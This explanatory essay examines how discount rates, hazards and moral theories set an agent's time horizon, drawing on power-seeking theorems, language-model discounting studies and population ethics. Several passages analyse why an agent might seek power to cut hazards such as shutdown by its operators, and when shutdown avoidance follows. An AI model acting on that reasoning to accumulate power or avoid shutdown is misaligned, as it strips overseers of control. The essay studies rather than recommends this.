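| Yearly discount rate | Longest delay for a choice of three states |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4 years |
| 3% | 13.5 years |
| 1% | 40.5 years |
| 0.1% | 405 years |

An agent with a discount rate of 100% values a reward a year away at 37% of one today. Few people would call it farsighted, yet it would usually wait almost five months for the choice of three states. Even an agent that halves a reward's value for each day of delay would usually wait 14 hours. Impatience therefore deters an agent only from slow routes to power. If an agent could gain control of a large budget in an afternoon, a discount rate high enough to deter it from a fifty-year plan would make almost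 no difference. Technology that shortens the route affects behaviour in the same way as greater patience.

Power often grows gradually, so the agent must also decide when to stop accumulating it. In *Why wait?*, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) derive one rule for such decisions across biology, economics and machine learning, which is that an agent should wait until the reward's growth rate falls to the discount rate. If a resource starts at zero and grows by the same amount each year, its growth rate after t years is 1/t, so the best time to use it is after 1/ρ years, where ρ is the annual discount rate. That is one year at a rate of 100%, 33 years at 3% and 1,000 years at 0.1%. Agents at all three rates accumulate resources before using them, and the more patient ones do so for longer.

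The result is sharper when resources compound. If they grow by 5% a year indefinitely, an agent with a discount rate of 6% uses them at once, while an agent with a rate of 4% never does. The 4% agent keeps waiting because its discount rate is below the growth rate, even though it isn't especially patient by the standards of the table.

### Impatience and hazard

An agent can give less weight to later times for two reasons. It may have a pure time preference, so that a reward counts for less because it comes later, even if it is certain to arrive. Or it may face a hazard, a chance in each period that it will not be there to receive the reward. Tannira and Bettencourt note that reinforcement learning researchers often interpret γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) models people who have no pure time preference and whose discount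 rate is the sum of their individual risk of death and the risk of human extinction. If they are purely selfish, they don't distinguish between the two risks.

As long as the hazard is fixed, the agent makes the same choices whether its discount rate comes from impatience or danger. In the three-state example, an agent with a pure time preference of 1.1% a year would accept a delay of up to about 37 years, and so would one with a pure time preference of 0.1% and a hazard of 1%.

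Their choices differ once power can reduce the hazard. Suppose each agent already has a state worth r a year, and no better state is available. It can enjoy this state now, or spend T years without reward to acquire enough power to remove all hazards. The agent with only a pure time preference has no hazard to remove, so it should not wait. For the other agent, the state is worth r/0.011 with the hazard and r/0.001 without it, which is 11 times as much. Waiting is better as long as e^(−0.011T) exceeds 1/11, which allows a delay of up to 218 years. If the power would only halve the hazard, the limit is 55 years.

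A hazard can therefore give an agent a reason to seek power even when power offers it no new options. Economists call spending that makes a loss less likely "self-protection". *Consumption, Investment, and Healthcare with Aging* (2019) contrasts older models, in which households take mortality as given, with models in which they can spend money to reduce it. In the paper's model, healthcare slows the rise of mortality with age but does not stop it, which is closer to the case where the agent can reduce its hazard but not eliminate it.

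This argument has limits. *The Family of Alpha,[a,b] Stochastic Orders* (2019) gives conditions under which an agent prefers less self-protection even though more would leave it better off on average. Protection makes a loss less likely, but it also makes the worst outcome worse, because the agent may spend resources on protection and still suffer the loss. Power can also create hazards if it provokes opposition. An agent whose main risk is shutdown by its operators might protect itself better by remaining trustworthy.

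*The Paradox of Doom* argues that acknowledging extinction risk reduces the incentive to prevent it. For example, with a pure time preference of 0.1%, a future that provides one unit of value a year is worth 500 units if the hazard is 0.1% and about 91 if it is 1%. Permanently cutting the hazard by 0.01 percentage points adds 26 units in the safer case but only 0.8 in the more dangerous one, because other risks will probably end that future anyway. Removing the hazard entirely adds 500 units in the safer case and 909 in the more dangerous one. A higher hazard therefore makes small reductions less valuable but complete security more valuable, and complete security may require far more power.

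For a moral theory, it matters whose survival is at risk. A selfish agent loses everything when it dies, but if a theory also counts other people, their lives still have value after the agent's death. Under such a theory, the agent's risk of dying reduces the value of plans that only it can carry out, but gives it no reason to care less about people who will live later.

### Patience and planning ability

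An agent may also neglect the distant future because it can't work out what will happen there. Suppose an agent has a γ of 0.9999 but can examine only the next ten steps. In the stop-or-wait example with a delay of 100 periods, it sees no reward from waiting, so it stops at once. An agent with a γ of 0.5 also stops at once, but because it discounts the delayed reward too heavily. Telling both agents what they would find after the delay would usually change the first agent's decision but not the second's.

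The theorems do not cover agents with limited planning ability, because they assume that the agent finds the optimal policy for its γ, however far ahead it must look. A limited planner that cares about the future might rely on power more heavily than an ideal one. An ideal planner can head straight for the outcome it wants, but one that can't see that far ahead may follow the rule of thumb that money and freedom of action usually turn out to be useful.

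A model can also appear patient because it plans poorly. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) offered the small language model Qwen3-4B a choice between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some prompts set a deadline of between one and five years, which only the smaller payment could meet. The model still chose the ten-year option about half the time, and its answers depended mainly on the order of the options. Several frontier models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI passed the same test at least 95% of the time.

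### Measured discounting in language models

Researchers have tried to measure the patience of language models by offering them money now or more money later. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2025) report the most systematic results in *EconEvals*. They asked 16 models to choose on behalf of a user between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. The yearly interest rates that best fitted the answers ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the stop-or-wait example, these rates would correspond to maximum delays of about 11 and 3.6 years. Most of the models were fairly consistent, and changing the user's name made little difference.

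Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and various amounts 1 to 60 months later. A hyperbolic curve, on which the discount rate falls as the delay grows, fitted GPT-4o's answers closely, while a curve with a constant rate fitted them poorly. The hyperbolic curve also fitted larger models' answers better. The main analysis left out models whose answers did not produce a consistent curve.

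Other tests cast doubt on whether such numbers describe a stable preference. On a standard questionnaire, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found that models discounted three to eight times less steeply than people. When they then varied the later payment to find the exact point at which two Qwen models changed their answers, the apparent patience disappeared. Qwen3-4B's average discount rate was about 30 times its questionnaire result, and when prompted to reason first, the model preferred $31 today to $620 in a week. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) likewise found that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not respond to delays and premiums in a way that fits any normal pattern of discounting.

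The answers also depend on the prompt and the user. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025), future-oriented prompts could shift reasoning models towards later rewards. In a related test, *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (He, Goethals and colleagues, 2026) asked five models how much compensation a user should accept for a one-hour delay and varied the user's country. The average was $12.20 for European countries and $7.50 for African ones. Two models' answers closely followed national differences in income, which suggests that these models were estimating the value of the user's time. Another model gave the maximum of $25 for every country under one wording of the question but not under two others.

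These experiments can show how a model advises or acts for a user in small financial decisions, and which models favour waiting more than others. They are much weaker evidence of how a model would weigh its own future options. Someone who takes $100 now can invest it, so a rate of 5% may be sound financial advice without any pure time preference. Discounting money also doesn't imply discounting welfare, since a person can accept the market interest rate on savings and still think that suffering matters equally whenever it happens. Fish and colleagues treat their scores mainly as a way to rank models and leave open whether the rates apply in other settings. The longest delay in either their study or that of Mazeika and colleagues was five years, but yearly rates of 1% and 0.1% lead to clearly different choices only over decades or centuries.

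## How far ahead do discounting and undiscounted total theories look?

Economists who study discounting recommend rates of pure time preference between zero and 8% a year. At 8%, an agent would usually accept a delay of about five years for a wider choice of outcomes, and at 0.1% it would accept about four centuries. A theory that adds up all welfare without discounting has no built-in time horizon, so it resembles the γ = 1 case of the power-seeking theorems. The match is imperfect because the shutdown results for γ = 1 use a long-run average instead of a total, and because the risk of extinction can limit even an undiscounted theory to a horizon of centuries.

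### Pure time preference and the Ramsey equation

Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, surveys discounted utilitarianism, the standard framework in the economics of long-term policy. It measures the value of a possible future by adding up welfare at each time, multiplied by a discount factor for that time:

V = Σ Δ(t) × N(t) × u(c(t))

Here N(t) is the number of people alive at time t, c(t) is their average consumption, and u gives the welfare of a person who consumes that much. The factor Δ(t) is the weight on welfare at time t. This weight falls each year at the rate δ, called the rate of pure time preference.

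A benefit can also count for less because the people who receive it are richer. The Ramsey equation adds the two effects together to give r, the discount rate on consumption:

r = δ + ηg

The growth rate of consumption per person is g, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people become richer. With η = 1, an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much.

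The climate economist Nicholas Stern used δ = 0.1%, η = 1 and g = 1.3%, which gives r = 1.4%. After a century of 1.3% growth, people consume 3.7 times as much as today, so an extra dollar is worth 27% as much to them. Applying δ as well reduces this to 25%. Only δ applies to relief from a given amount of pain, so that relief in 100 years counts for 90% as much as the same relief today.

In the theorems, a reward represents how good a state is, so the discount factor γ corresponds to δ, not r. Growth changes the rewards. A charity that saves money for people who will be richer can expect each dollar to do less good, even if its moral theory gives their welfare full weight. If later people are poorer, growth is negative and each saved dollar does more good.

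### Arguments for a zero rate

Henry Sidgwick, Frank Ramsey and Derek Parfit all rejected pure time preference on grounds of impartiality. On this view, curing someone's headache this year is as good as curing the same headache, in the same person and circumstances, in any other year. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyment "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on a weak imagination.

Mogensen replies in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that people can care more about some lives than others without giving anyone a lower moral status. A man who cares most about his wife doesn't think everybody else should care most about her too. If the present generation has a similar relationship with the next one, it may have a reason to favour the next generation over later ones.

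Another argument for a zero rate, which Greaves attributes to the economist Tyler Cowen, concerns a woman called Sarah who could live in this century or the next. Her life would go slightly better in the next century. With δ = 1%, a delay of 100 years reduces the weight on her welfare to 37%. Discounted utilitarianism therefore ranks the later life as worse, although it is better for Sarah and does not change anyone else's welfare. A defender of discounting can answer that the formula represents what present people have reason to do, not which outcome is better overall. Critics respond that it would then be clearer to keep an impartial measure of value and add a separate principle that permits people to favour those close to them.

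Discounting also creates a problem about the past. If δ applies to the past as well as the future, a death two centuries ago was worse than a similar death today. If it applies only to the future, the value of an event depends on when someone evaluates it, and people can foresee that they will regret their own decisions. Mogensen accepts this consequence for societies. A society consists of different people at different times, with different loyalties, so we have no reason to expect their preferences to agree.

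### Arguments for a positive rate

One argument for discounting is that without it, an endless stream of 1 unit of welfare a year and an endless stream of 2 units a year both add up to infinity, so the totals can't show that the second is better. Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved more general results in the 1960s, showing that treating all times equally conflicts with other plausible conditions on how to rank infinite streams.

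A short example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose that a stream contains a single unit of welfare, in year 1. An impartial ranking treats it as equal to a stream with its single unit in year 2, year 1,000, or any other later year. The later the unit comes, the longer the stream matches the empty stream, which contains no welfare. If the ranking must also be continuous, meaning that such a gradual change cannot make the value jump, the empty stream has to be at least as good as the first one. But the first stream is better, since it has more welfare in year 1 and no less in any other year.

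Greaves describes several replies. Lars-Gunnar Svensson showed that a complete and impartial ranking is possible without the continuity condition. Others point out that humanity will not last forever, so the paradoxes do not arise for the actual world. Partha Dasgupta's reply, the most relevant here, is that even if infinite streams require a positive rate, any positive rate will do, including 10⁻¹⁰⁰% a year. An agent with that rate would usually wait up to about 4 × 10¹⁰¹ years for a choice of three states instead of one. The results of Koopmans and Diamond therefore do not support the much higher rates that make an agent short-sighted in practice.

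Partiality could justify a higher discount rate, at least for a while. Mogensen examines "discounting for kinship", on which people may care most about their children, somewhat less about their grandchildren, and still less about each later generation. For an individual, this reason applies only to their own descendants. Mogensen suggests that on global questions, such as climate policy, the relevant group may be everyone now alive, whose children make up the whole next generation.

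Parfit objected that kinship cannot support a constant rate, because people should not care less about their own descendants than about strangers. Mogensen agrees. A constant rate of 1.5% a year, for example, would give people living 500 years from now a weight of 1/1,710. This would be justified only if present people could also put one unit of their own welfare above one unit for each of 1,710 living strangers. Mogensen thinks the weight should plausibly never fall below 1/500. A very large future population could still dominate the decision at that weight, since 50,000 years of steady welfare would count for as much as a century at full weight.

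Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, defends the stronger view that closeness in time always strengthens some duties, including the duty to save lives. In Lloyd's main example, a person in a bunker can disable one of two missiles. The first will kill 5,000 people in five days and the second will kill 6,000 people in seventy years. Many people think the person should stop the first. This intuition supports a discount rate of only about 0.26% a year, which is enough to offset the difference in deaths. In a survey by Shane Frederick that Lloyd cites, the median respondent thought that saving 324 lives in 100 years was as good as saving 100 lives this year, which corresponds to about 1.2% a year. However, 64% of respondents also said that a death next year and a death in 100 years were equally bad.

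Lloyd also rejects a constant rate, because if the rate is constant and positive, saving a billion people after a long enough delay counts for less than saving one person today. At 1.5%, that delay is just under 1,400 years. Lloyd concludes that the weight on later lives must level off above zero. So both defences of pure time preference support some extra concern for the near future, but not neglect of the distant future.

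The remaining argument is that a zero rate demands too much saving. Kenneth Arrow calculated that, under plausible conditions, it would require people to save more than two thirds of their income for later generations. A simple economy shows where such figures come from. Suppose that all income comes from capital with a fixed return R, and that people save a share s of it. Capital and consumption then both grow at the rate sR. On the best path, the return equals the discount rate in the Ramsey equation, so R = δ + ηsR, which gives

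s = (R − δ)/(ηR).

With δ = 0, the best saving rate is 1/η, or 67% if η is 1.5. With a return of 5% and a δ of 1.5%, it falls to 47%. If η is 3, the best saving rate is 33% with δ = 0 and 23% with δ = 1.5%. In this example, doubling η reduces saving more than adding pure time preference does, which supports Dasgupta's view that a zero rate of pure time preference need not lead to extreme sacrifice. Cowen and Parfit also reply that one can value later welfare equally without believing that anyone has a duty to maximise the total.

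Saving is a form of resource accumulation, so these figures are directly relevant to power-seeking. Even a society with a rate of 1.5% would save a large part of its income.

### The rates that experts recommend

Stern thought that pure time preference should be zero, and the 0.1% in his calculation represents a yearly risk of human extinction. William Nordhaus used a δ of 1.5% and argued that the overall discount rate should match the returns people can earn in financial markets. On this view, these returns reflect how willing people are to give up consumption now for more later. Greaves replies that even if people discount their own later welfare, it doesn't follow that governments should discount the welfare of people in later generations.

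Other experts disagree just as widely. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed academics who had published on discounting in leading economics journals. Among the 180 who recommended a rate of pure time preference, the most common answer was zero, the median was 0.5%, the mean was 1.1% and the highest was 8%. About 38% chose a rate between zero and 0.1%. The experts agreed more closely on the overall discount rate. Their median recommendation was 2%, and more than three quarters found that rate acceptable.

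We can compare these positions with the delay thresholds using a theory's tail share, the fraction of its total weight on the future that falls after a given delay. If total welfare is the same every year, the tail share after T years is e^(−δT). In the earlier example, an agent could either settle now for one state or wait T years without reward for the best of three. Waiting is better for most draws of the rewards when the tail share after T years is more than two thirds.

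| Source of the rate | δ per year | Longest delay for a choice of three states | Tail share after 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 405 years | 90% |
| Drupp and colleagues, median | 0.5% | 81 years | 61% |
| Drupp and colleagues, mean | 1.1% | 37 years | 33% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 27 years | 22% |
| Drupp and colleagues, highest | 8% | 5 years | 0.03% |

The disagreement over discount rates matters mainly for slow plans, such as building an institution or an endowment. A plan that takes 50 years to produce its benefits would usually be worthwhile at the median rate but not at Nordhaus's, while one that takes three years would usually be worthwhile at every rate in the table.

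The survey doesn't directly measure how plausible each moral theory is, because Drupp and colleagues asked experts for advice to an international organisation, and 80% of them thought that both ethical considerations and forecasts of financial returns should affect the overall rate. Experts can also agree on that rate while disagreeing about ethics. Nesje, Drupp and Freeman (2023), in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support among philosophers for the same overall rate of 2%. Someone with no pure time preference could reach this figure, for example with η = 1 and growth of 2%. The sample was small, with 29 philosophers according to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*.

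A few writers argue for a negative discount rate. Price (2024) argues in *Why We Should Negatively Discount the Well-Being of Future Generations* that people who deserve more should have priority and that moral progress will probably make later people more deserving. A negative rate corresponds to a γ above 1, outside the range that the power-seeking theorems cover.

### Totalism and the distant future

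A zero rate of pure time preference doesn't determine how to compare futures with different numbers of people. For example, an undiscounted theory could value average welfare per person. Totalism holds that an outcome is better when the total welfare of everyone who ever lives is greater. It therefore counts additional happy lives as an improvement, and there could be a great many of them.

Nick Bostrom's 2003 article *Astronomical Waste* considers what an undiscounted total theory implies if humanity can settle other parts of the universe. Each year of delay wastes the energy of stars that could have supported an enormous population. But the stars will last for billions of years, so even a long delay would waste only a small fraction of the total. For a totalist, ensuring that humanity reaches them therefore matters far more than reaching them quickly. Bostrom calculates that reducing the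 risk of human extinction, or of a comparable catastrophe, by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill generalise this conclusion. They argue that, in today's most important decisions, the best options are those near-best for the far future, which might begin a century from now. Their argument relies on how many people could live later. If the expected number is 10²⁴, lowering the chance of extinction by one in a trillion saves a trillion lives in expectation. They also consider saving money until someone finds a better way to use it, which is a direct case of option preservation.

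Critics object that nobody can predict the effects of present actions so far ahead, and that decisions should not depend on such tiny probabilities. These objections concern how much an agent can achieve by acting for the distant future, not how much the distant future matters morally. An agent could therefore accept them and still want to keep its options open in case it learns more.

### Totals and averages

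Totalism differs from the γ = 1 case of the shutdown results. That case concerns average-optimal agents, and two outcomes can have the same long-run average even when a totalist would prefer one to the other.

Suppose humanity produces one unit of welfare every year until it dies out, and nothing has any value afterwards. Total welfare is 1,000 units if humanity lasts 1,000 years, and a billion units if it lasts a billion years. The long-run average is zero either way, because the empty years after extinction go on forever. A totalist has an overwhelming reason to prefer the longer future, whereas an agent that cares only about the long-run average is indifferent.

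The two criteria can also disagree about futures that never end. Suppose one stream provides 10 units a year for a century and 1 unit a year after that, while another provides 1 unit a year throughout. Both have a long-run average of 1. The first is 900 units ahead at the end of the century and stays ahead by that amount, but both totals are infinite, so comparing the totals doesn't reveal the difference.

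The overtaking criterion ranks one stream above another if, from some point on, its running total is always greater. In this case, it ranks the first stream higher. It leaves some pairs unranked, such as 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, because the first stream's total is greater after every odd step but equal after every even one.

Blackwell optimality is another close match to totalism. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal at every γ between some threshold and 1. This criterion ranks the first alternating stream above the second, because the first has its rewards one step earlier and so is better at every γ below 1. It also chooses between policies that a totalist, who has no reason to favour earlier rewards, would consider equal. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe a small environment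 in which two policies both earn a total reward of 2, but only one of them is Blackwell-optimal.

Turner and colleagues use both Blackwell and average optimality. They define the optimal policies at γ = 1 as those that remain optimal as γ approaches 1, which makes them Blackwell-optimal. Proposition 6.9, which requires the copy condition, applies to this case. The shutdown results use the long-run average.

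The difference affects the earlier count in the eight-state world, where going right beat shutting down by 7 to 1 under average reward but lost by 7 to 6 with any discounting. The overtaking criterion gives the same result as discounting, because a reward of zero at the room's entrance leaves the running total permanently one unit behind. But this example depends on tied rewards, and Turner showed in his thesis that Blackwell-optimal and average-optimal policies lead to different long-run outcomes only for a negligible set of goals. In an endless environment, an agent close to totalism would therefore usually avoid shutdown too.

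The larger problem is that the real environment probably won't last forever. The theorems for γ = 1 compare the recurrent states an agent could end up in. If the universe eventually becomes unable to support life, every course of action leads to the same final state, with no welfare in it. Dewanto and Gallagher point out that the average reward is then zero for every policy, so all policies are average-optimal. Corollary 6.14, the result behind shutdown avoidance, does not apply when there is only one final state.

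An undiscounted total still distinguishes between policies in a finite universe, and it can give a reason to keep options open. Suppose the future lasts L years and an undiscounted agent again chooses between one state now and the best of three after T years without reward. The tail share after T years is 1 − T/L, which is above two thirds when T is less than L/3, so the agent would usually wait for up to a third of the remaining future. With a billion years left, that is about 333 million years. This result comes from the details of the example, not from the theorems about average reward.

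### Extinction risk as a limit on the horizon

The future may also end early, and a constant risk of this affects choices in the same way as impatience. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that if the chance of termination is p at each step, whatever the agent does, the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted total with γ = 1 − p. Stern's 0.1% is a discount rate of this kind.

Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* applies this reasoning to claims about the huge value of preventing extinction. In its simplest model, each century that humanity survives is worth v, and the risk of extinction is r in every century. The expected value of the future is

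v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries of welfare if the risk is 20% per century, and 99 centuries if it is 1%. A risk of 20% per century is about 0.22% a year, so a totalist who expects it to continue would usually wait no more than 182 years for the choice of three states, which is less than Stern's rate allows.

The model also limits the value of making this century safer. Suppose an action removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The action raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. If humanity survives the century, the expected value of the future, including this century, is v/r. The action is therefore worth fr × v/r = fv. Even removing all of this century's risk is worth only v, or one century of welfare. Since the value of the action does not depend on r, people who think extinction is likely have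 no more reason to make a given proportional cut than people who think it is unlikely.

The conclusion changes if the danger is temporary. Some longtermists believe that humanity is living in a "time of perils", after which the risk will become very low. Suppose that the risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in each later one. If humanity survives this century, its future is then worth 10,000v, so halving this century's risk is worth 1,000v. If the risk stayed at 20%, the same action would be worth 0.5v. Thorstad argues that the case for such a large and lasting fall in risk is weak. Longtermists reply that settling many planets would make it hard for any single disaster to kill everyone, although this helps less against dangers that could spread between settlements, such as a hostile AI system.

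Growth can lengthen the horizon even if the risk stays constant. If a civilisation spreads through space at a steady speed in all directions, the volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, and its welfare might grow in proportion. With a constant risk of 20% per century, the longest delay for the choice of three states would then be about 1,300 years instead of 182. Expected welfare over all time stays finite because the chance of survival falls exponentially, which eventually outpaces any growth of that kind.

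A totalist's horizon therefore depends heavily on beliefs about later risk. With steady welfare, the longest delay is about 400,000 years if the risk falls from 20% to 0.01% after the present century, but 182 years if it never falls. Two people who accept the same undiscounted theory but disagree about the chance of extinction could differ more in how long they would wait than Stern and Nordhaus do.

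## Are person-affecting and presentist theories concerned only with the near term?

Presentism, which counts only the people alive at the time of choice, is a near-term theory unless those people live much longer than people do now. Other person-affecting views can cover a much longer period. One that gives no reason to create happy people may still give full weight to suffering thousands of years from now, and some versions value the quality of later lives as totalism does. These views all restrict whose welfare counts, rather than reducing the weight of welfare by a fixed proportion each year, as exponential discounting does.

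### Three person-affecting views

Jan Narveson summed up the person-affecting idea in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Totalism counts both as improvements. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, surveys several attempts to make Narveson's idea precise, including these:

- Presentism counts only people who exist when the agent chooses.
- Necessitarianism counts only people who will exist whatever the agent chooses. They can include people not yet born.
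- The procreation asymmetry holds that we have no moral reason to create a person just because their life would be good, but do have a reason not to create a person whose life would be bad.

*A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* credits Narveson with first formulating the asymmetry, in 1967. *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas 2019) develops several complete theories that include it. In a talk on the paper, Thomas explains the asymmetry's appeal in terms of complaints. Someone with a miserable life can complain about the decision to create them, but if nobody creates a happy person, there is no one to complain.

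Suppose a government buries toxic waste that will leak in 100 years and make many lives miserable. A presentist ignores the leak, because everyone alive today will be dead. A necessitarian counts the victims only if the same people would have been born without the waste. A defender of the asymmetry counts all of them.

| View | Whose welfare counts in a later year | Weight on the future |
|---|---|---|
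| Presentism | People alive today who are still alive then | Falls to zero as they die |
| Necessitarianism | People who exist then whatever the agent does | Usually falls slightly later, but can rise again |
| Procreation asymmetry | Everyone with a bad life, but not everyone with a good one | Differs for happiness and suffering |
| Totalism | Everyone | Equal for every person at every date |

Presentism can't be expressed as a discount rate, because a discount rate depends only on the date. For a presentist, a headache that a living person will have in 50 years matters as much as the same headache today, but a headache next year doesn't matter at all if the sufferer has yet to be conceived.

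### The non-identity problem

Most choices with large effects on the future also change who will live in it. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, gives the example of a carbon policy that changes when and how people conceive children, and so which children they have. If the government rejects the policy, later generations may have worse lives than the different people who would have existed under it. But if their lives are still worth living, the decision has not made them worse off, because they would not otherwise have existed. Derek Parfit called this the non-identity problem. It is a difficulty for person-affecting views because rejecting the policy still seems a mistake.

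Thomas's simplest case is a choice between creating Eve, with a welfare of 1, and a different person, with a welfare of 10. On "narrow" views, either choice is permissible, since neither person would be worse off than they could have been. On "wide" views, the agent ought to create the happier person, just as it ought to raise Eve's welfare from 1 to 10 if it could. Parfit held that the change of identity makes no difference. Thomas is less sure, and cites a counterexample from David Boonin in which Eve is a horse. A good life for a horse may contain much less welfare than a good human life, but breeding a horse instead of having a child does not seem wrong.

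This choice greatly affects a theory's time horizon. On Thomas's wide views, when two options lead to the same expected number of people, the one with more expected welfare is better, whoever receives it and whenever they live. If the options in the earlier choice between one state now and the best of three after a delay affect how well people live but not how many there are, a wide view agrees with undiscounted totalism. The agent would then usually wait for up to a third of humanity's remaining future if nothing threatened to end it sooner. The two theories differ on extinction, which changes the number of people.

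Thornley argues in *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* that neither narrow nor wide person-affecting views succeed. Narrow views give implausible verdicts when the agent has further options, and wide views have problems when the agent makes two choices in succession. Thornley thinks this dilemma supports doing more to reduce the risk of human extinction this century.

Arrhenius (2003), in *The person-affecting restriction, comparativism, and the moral status of potential people*, argues against views that treat people who exist in both of two outcomes differently from people who exist in only one. *The Person Affecting Restriction* raises a more basic doubt about whether such distinctions follow at all from the general person-affecting idea that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone.

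### How far ahead presentism looks

Suppose that everyone lives to exactly 80 and that there are equally many people of every age. The share of today's population still alive after t years is 1 − t/80, which falls in a straight line from 100% to zero. Today's people have an average of 40 years left. If each year of life has equal value, the fraction of their remaining life-years that lies more than T years ahead is

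tail share = (1 − T/80)².

Seventy-seven per cent of the life-years lie more than 10 years ahead, 56% more than 20 and 14% more than 50. The share beyond a given delay falls to two thirds, the threshold for the three-state choice, at about 15 years. Presentism therefore favours waiting for a gain that comes soon, but with a delay of 50 years, waiting would be best for only about 11% of reward draws.

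A constant discount rate of 2.8% gives the same limit of 15 years, but the two curves separate later. At that rate, 25% of the weight lies beyond 50 years and 11% beyond 80. Because the survivors get older, the presentist's weight falls by a growing proportion each year, from 1.25% at first to 2.5% after 40 years and 10% after 70.

The 15-year limit applies to the whole population. In this example, an agent acting only for a 20-year-old would usually wait up to 20 years, and one acting only for a 70-year-old would wait just over three years.

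Greaves finds few, if any, serious defenders of presentism, and its implications help explain why. Presentism ranks two futures as equally good if the choice between them doesn't affect anyone alive now. This holds even if the futures contain equally many people, all born after the choice, and everyone's life is blissful in one and hellish in the other.

A presentist could reply that people alive today care about what happens after their deaths. That makes the hellish future worse in practice, but only because present people happen to dislike it, so the objection would return if they stopped caring. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, rejects the restriction, arguing that people in the distant future already have a moral status as "expected persons", which gives them at least some rights.

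### Life extension

The 80-year limit comes from human biology, not from presentism. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only the interests of existing people and considers what would happen if AI more capable than any human transformed medicine. Bostrom assumes that existing people have 40 years left on average without such AI, but its medical advances could keep their yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

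If people alive today already had that constant risk, the tail share would be e^(−T/1400), and a presentist would usually wait up to 568 years for the choice of three states, longer than under Stern's 0.1% discount rate. The survivor curve would then have the same shape as an exponential discount curve, but a child born next year would still be given no weight.

Even a modest chance of such long lives can account for most of the expected years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that everyone now alive has a life expectancy of 1,400 years, and otherwise the 80-year limit applies. The expected number of years left per person is 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176, and 140 of them come from the unlikely case. The longest delay rises from 15 years to about 247. With a 1% chance, it rises only to about 20.

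Looking further ahead does not always make a presentist more willing to wait, however, because present people have to survive long enough to benefit. In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between never launching superintelligence and launching it now, with a probability x that it kills everyone. Launching gives people more expected years of life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any risk below about 97%.

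If the agent can also launch later, it has to weigh improvements in safety against deaths in the meantime. Suppose the launch would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone, and each person alive today has a one-in-40 chance of dying in each year before it. Without discounting, a short delay increases expected life-years only if it reduces the risk by more than about 1.9 percentage points per year. In most of the cases Bostrom calculates, the best delay is at most a few years. Longer delays are best when the initial risk is very high and safety research progresses slowly.

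Adding a discount rate of 3% makes the best delay longer in this model, because the agent cares less about the centuries it hopes to gain and relatively more about surviving the next few decades. A launch could irreversibly kill everyone, so in this case the more short-sighted agent keeps its options open for longer. The effect can reverse if life after a successful launch would also be much better, because an impatient agent wants to reach it sooner.

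Progress in life extension would make waiting more attractive. Bostrom considers a case in which people become confident that, even without superintelligence, the rate of age-related decline will fall by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for safer AI with less risk of dying than they would face in 10 years at current mortality rates. The old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. Bostrom expects people's concern for each other to make little overall difference, since the old may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and the young may want to hurry for their parents'.

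In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom treats Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent. Adding up life-years has troubling results. For example, it would favour killing 97% of people now if the other 3% then lived for 1,400 years each, because the average would be 42 years per person (0.03 × 1,400) instead of 40. The adding up causes this problem, not the restriction to existing people. When Bostrom assumes that extra years are worth less to people who already have many, the best delays become somewhat longer. A reply in the online discussion of the paper defends the person-affecting stance only as one possible part of a more plausible, complex view.

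The most common complaint about presentism would also still apply if people lived much longer. In *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit imagines that people discover a way to live for a thousand years that makes them unable to have children. They all choose it, and human history ends when they die. A presentist would look centuries ahead in this case and still see nothing wrong with human history ending this way.

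### People who will exist whatever we do

Necessitarianism usually adds only a few future people to those alive today. *Person-affecting views may be dominated* (2019) points out that small disturbances spread chaotically, so almost any action soon changes which children people conceive. If a choice had no effect on who was born for 10 years and then changed every birth, the limit in the survivor example would be about 17 years instead of 15. If it had no effect for 30 years, the limit would be about 23.

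The post then gives several reasons why the number of necessary people could still be enormous, including life extension and distant alien civilisations. Our actions cannot affect those civilisations until light from Earth could have reached them, so anyone alive there at that moment exists whatever we do. If those aliens live for a very long time, later signals or settlers from Earth could help or harm them. A necessitarian's weight on the future could therefore fall almost to zero within a century and rise again millions of years later, which cannot happen under any positive discount rate.

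Copying minds could have a similar effect. If a person survives a split as two people, and both count as having existed all along, then copies descended from present minds could form a vast population of necessary people. If the split instead ends the original person's life and creates two new people, copying would make little difference to the theory's horizon. A necessitarian's time horizon therefore depends partly on whether aliens exist and partly on which view of personal identity is correct.

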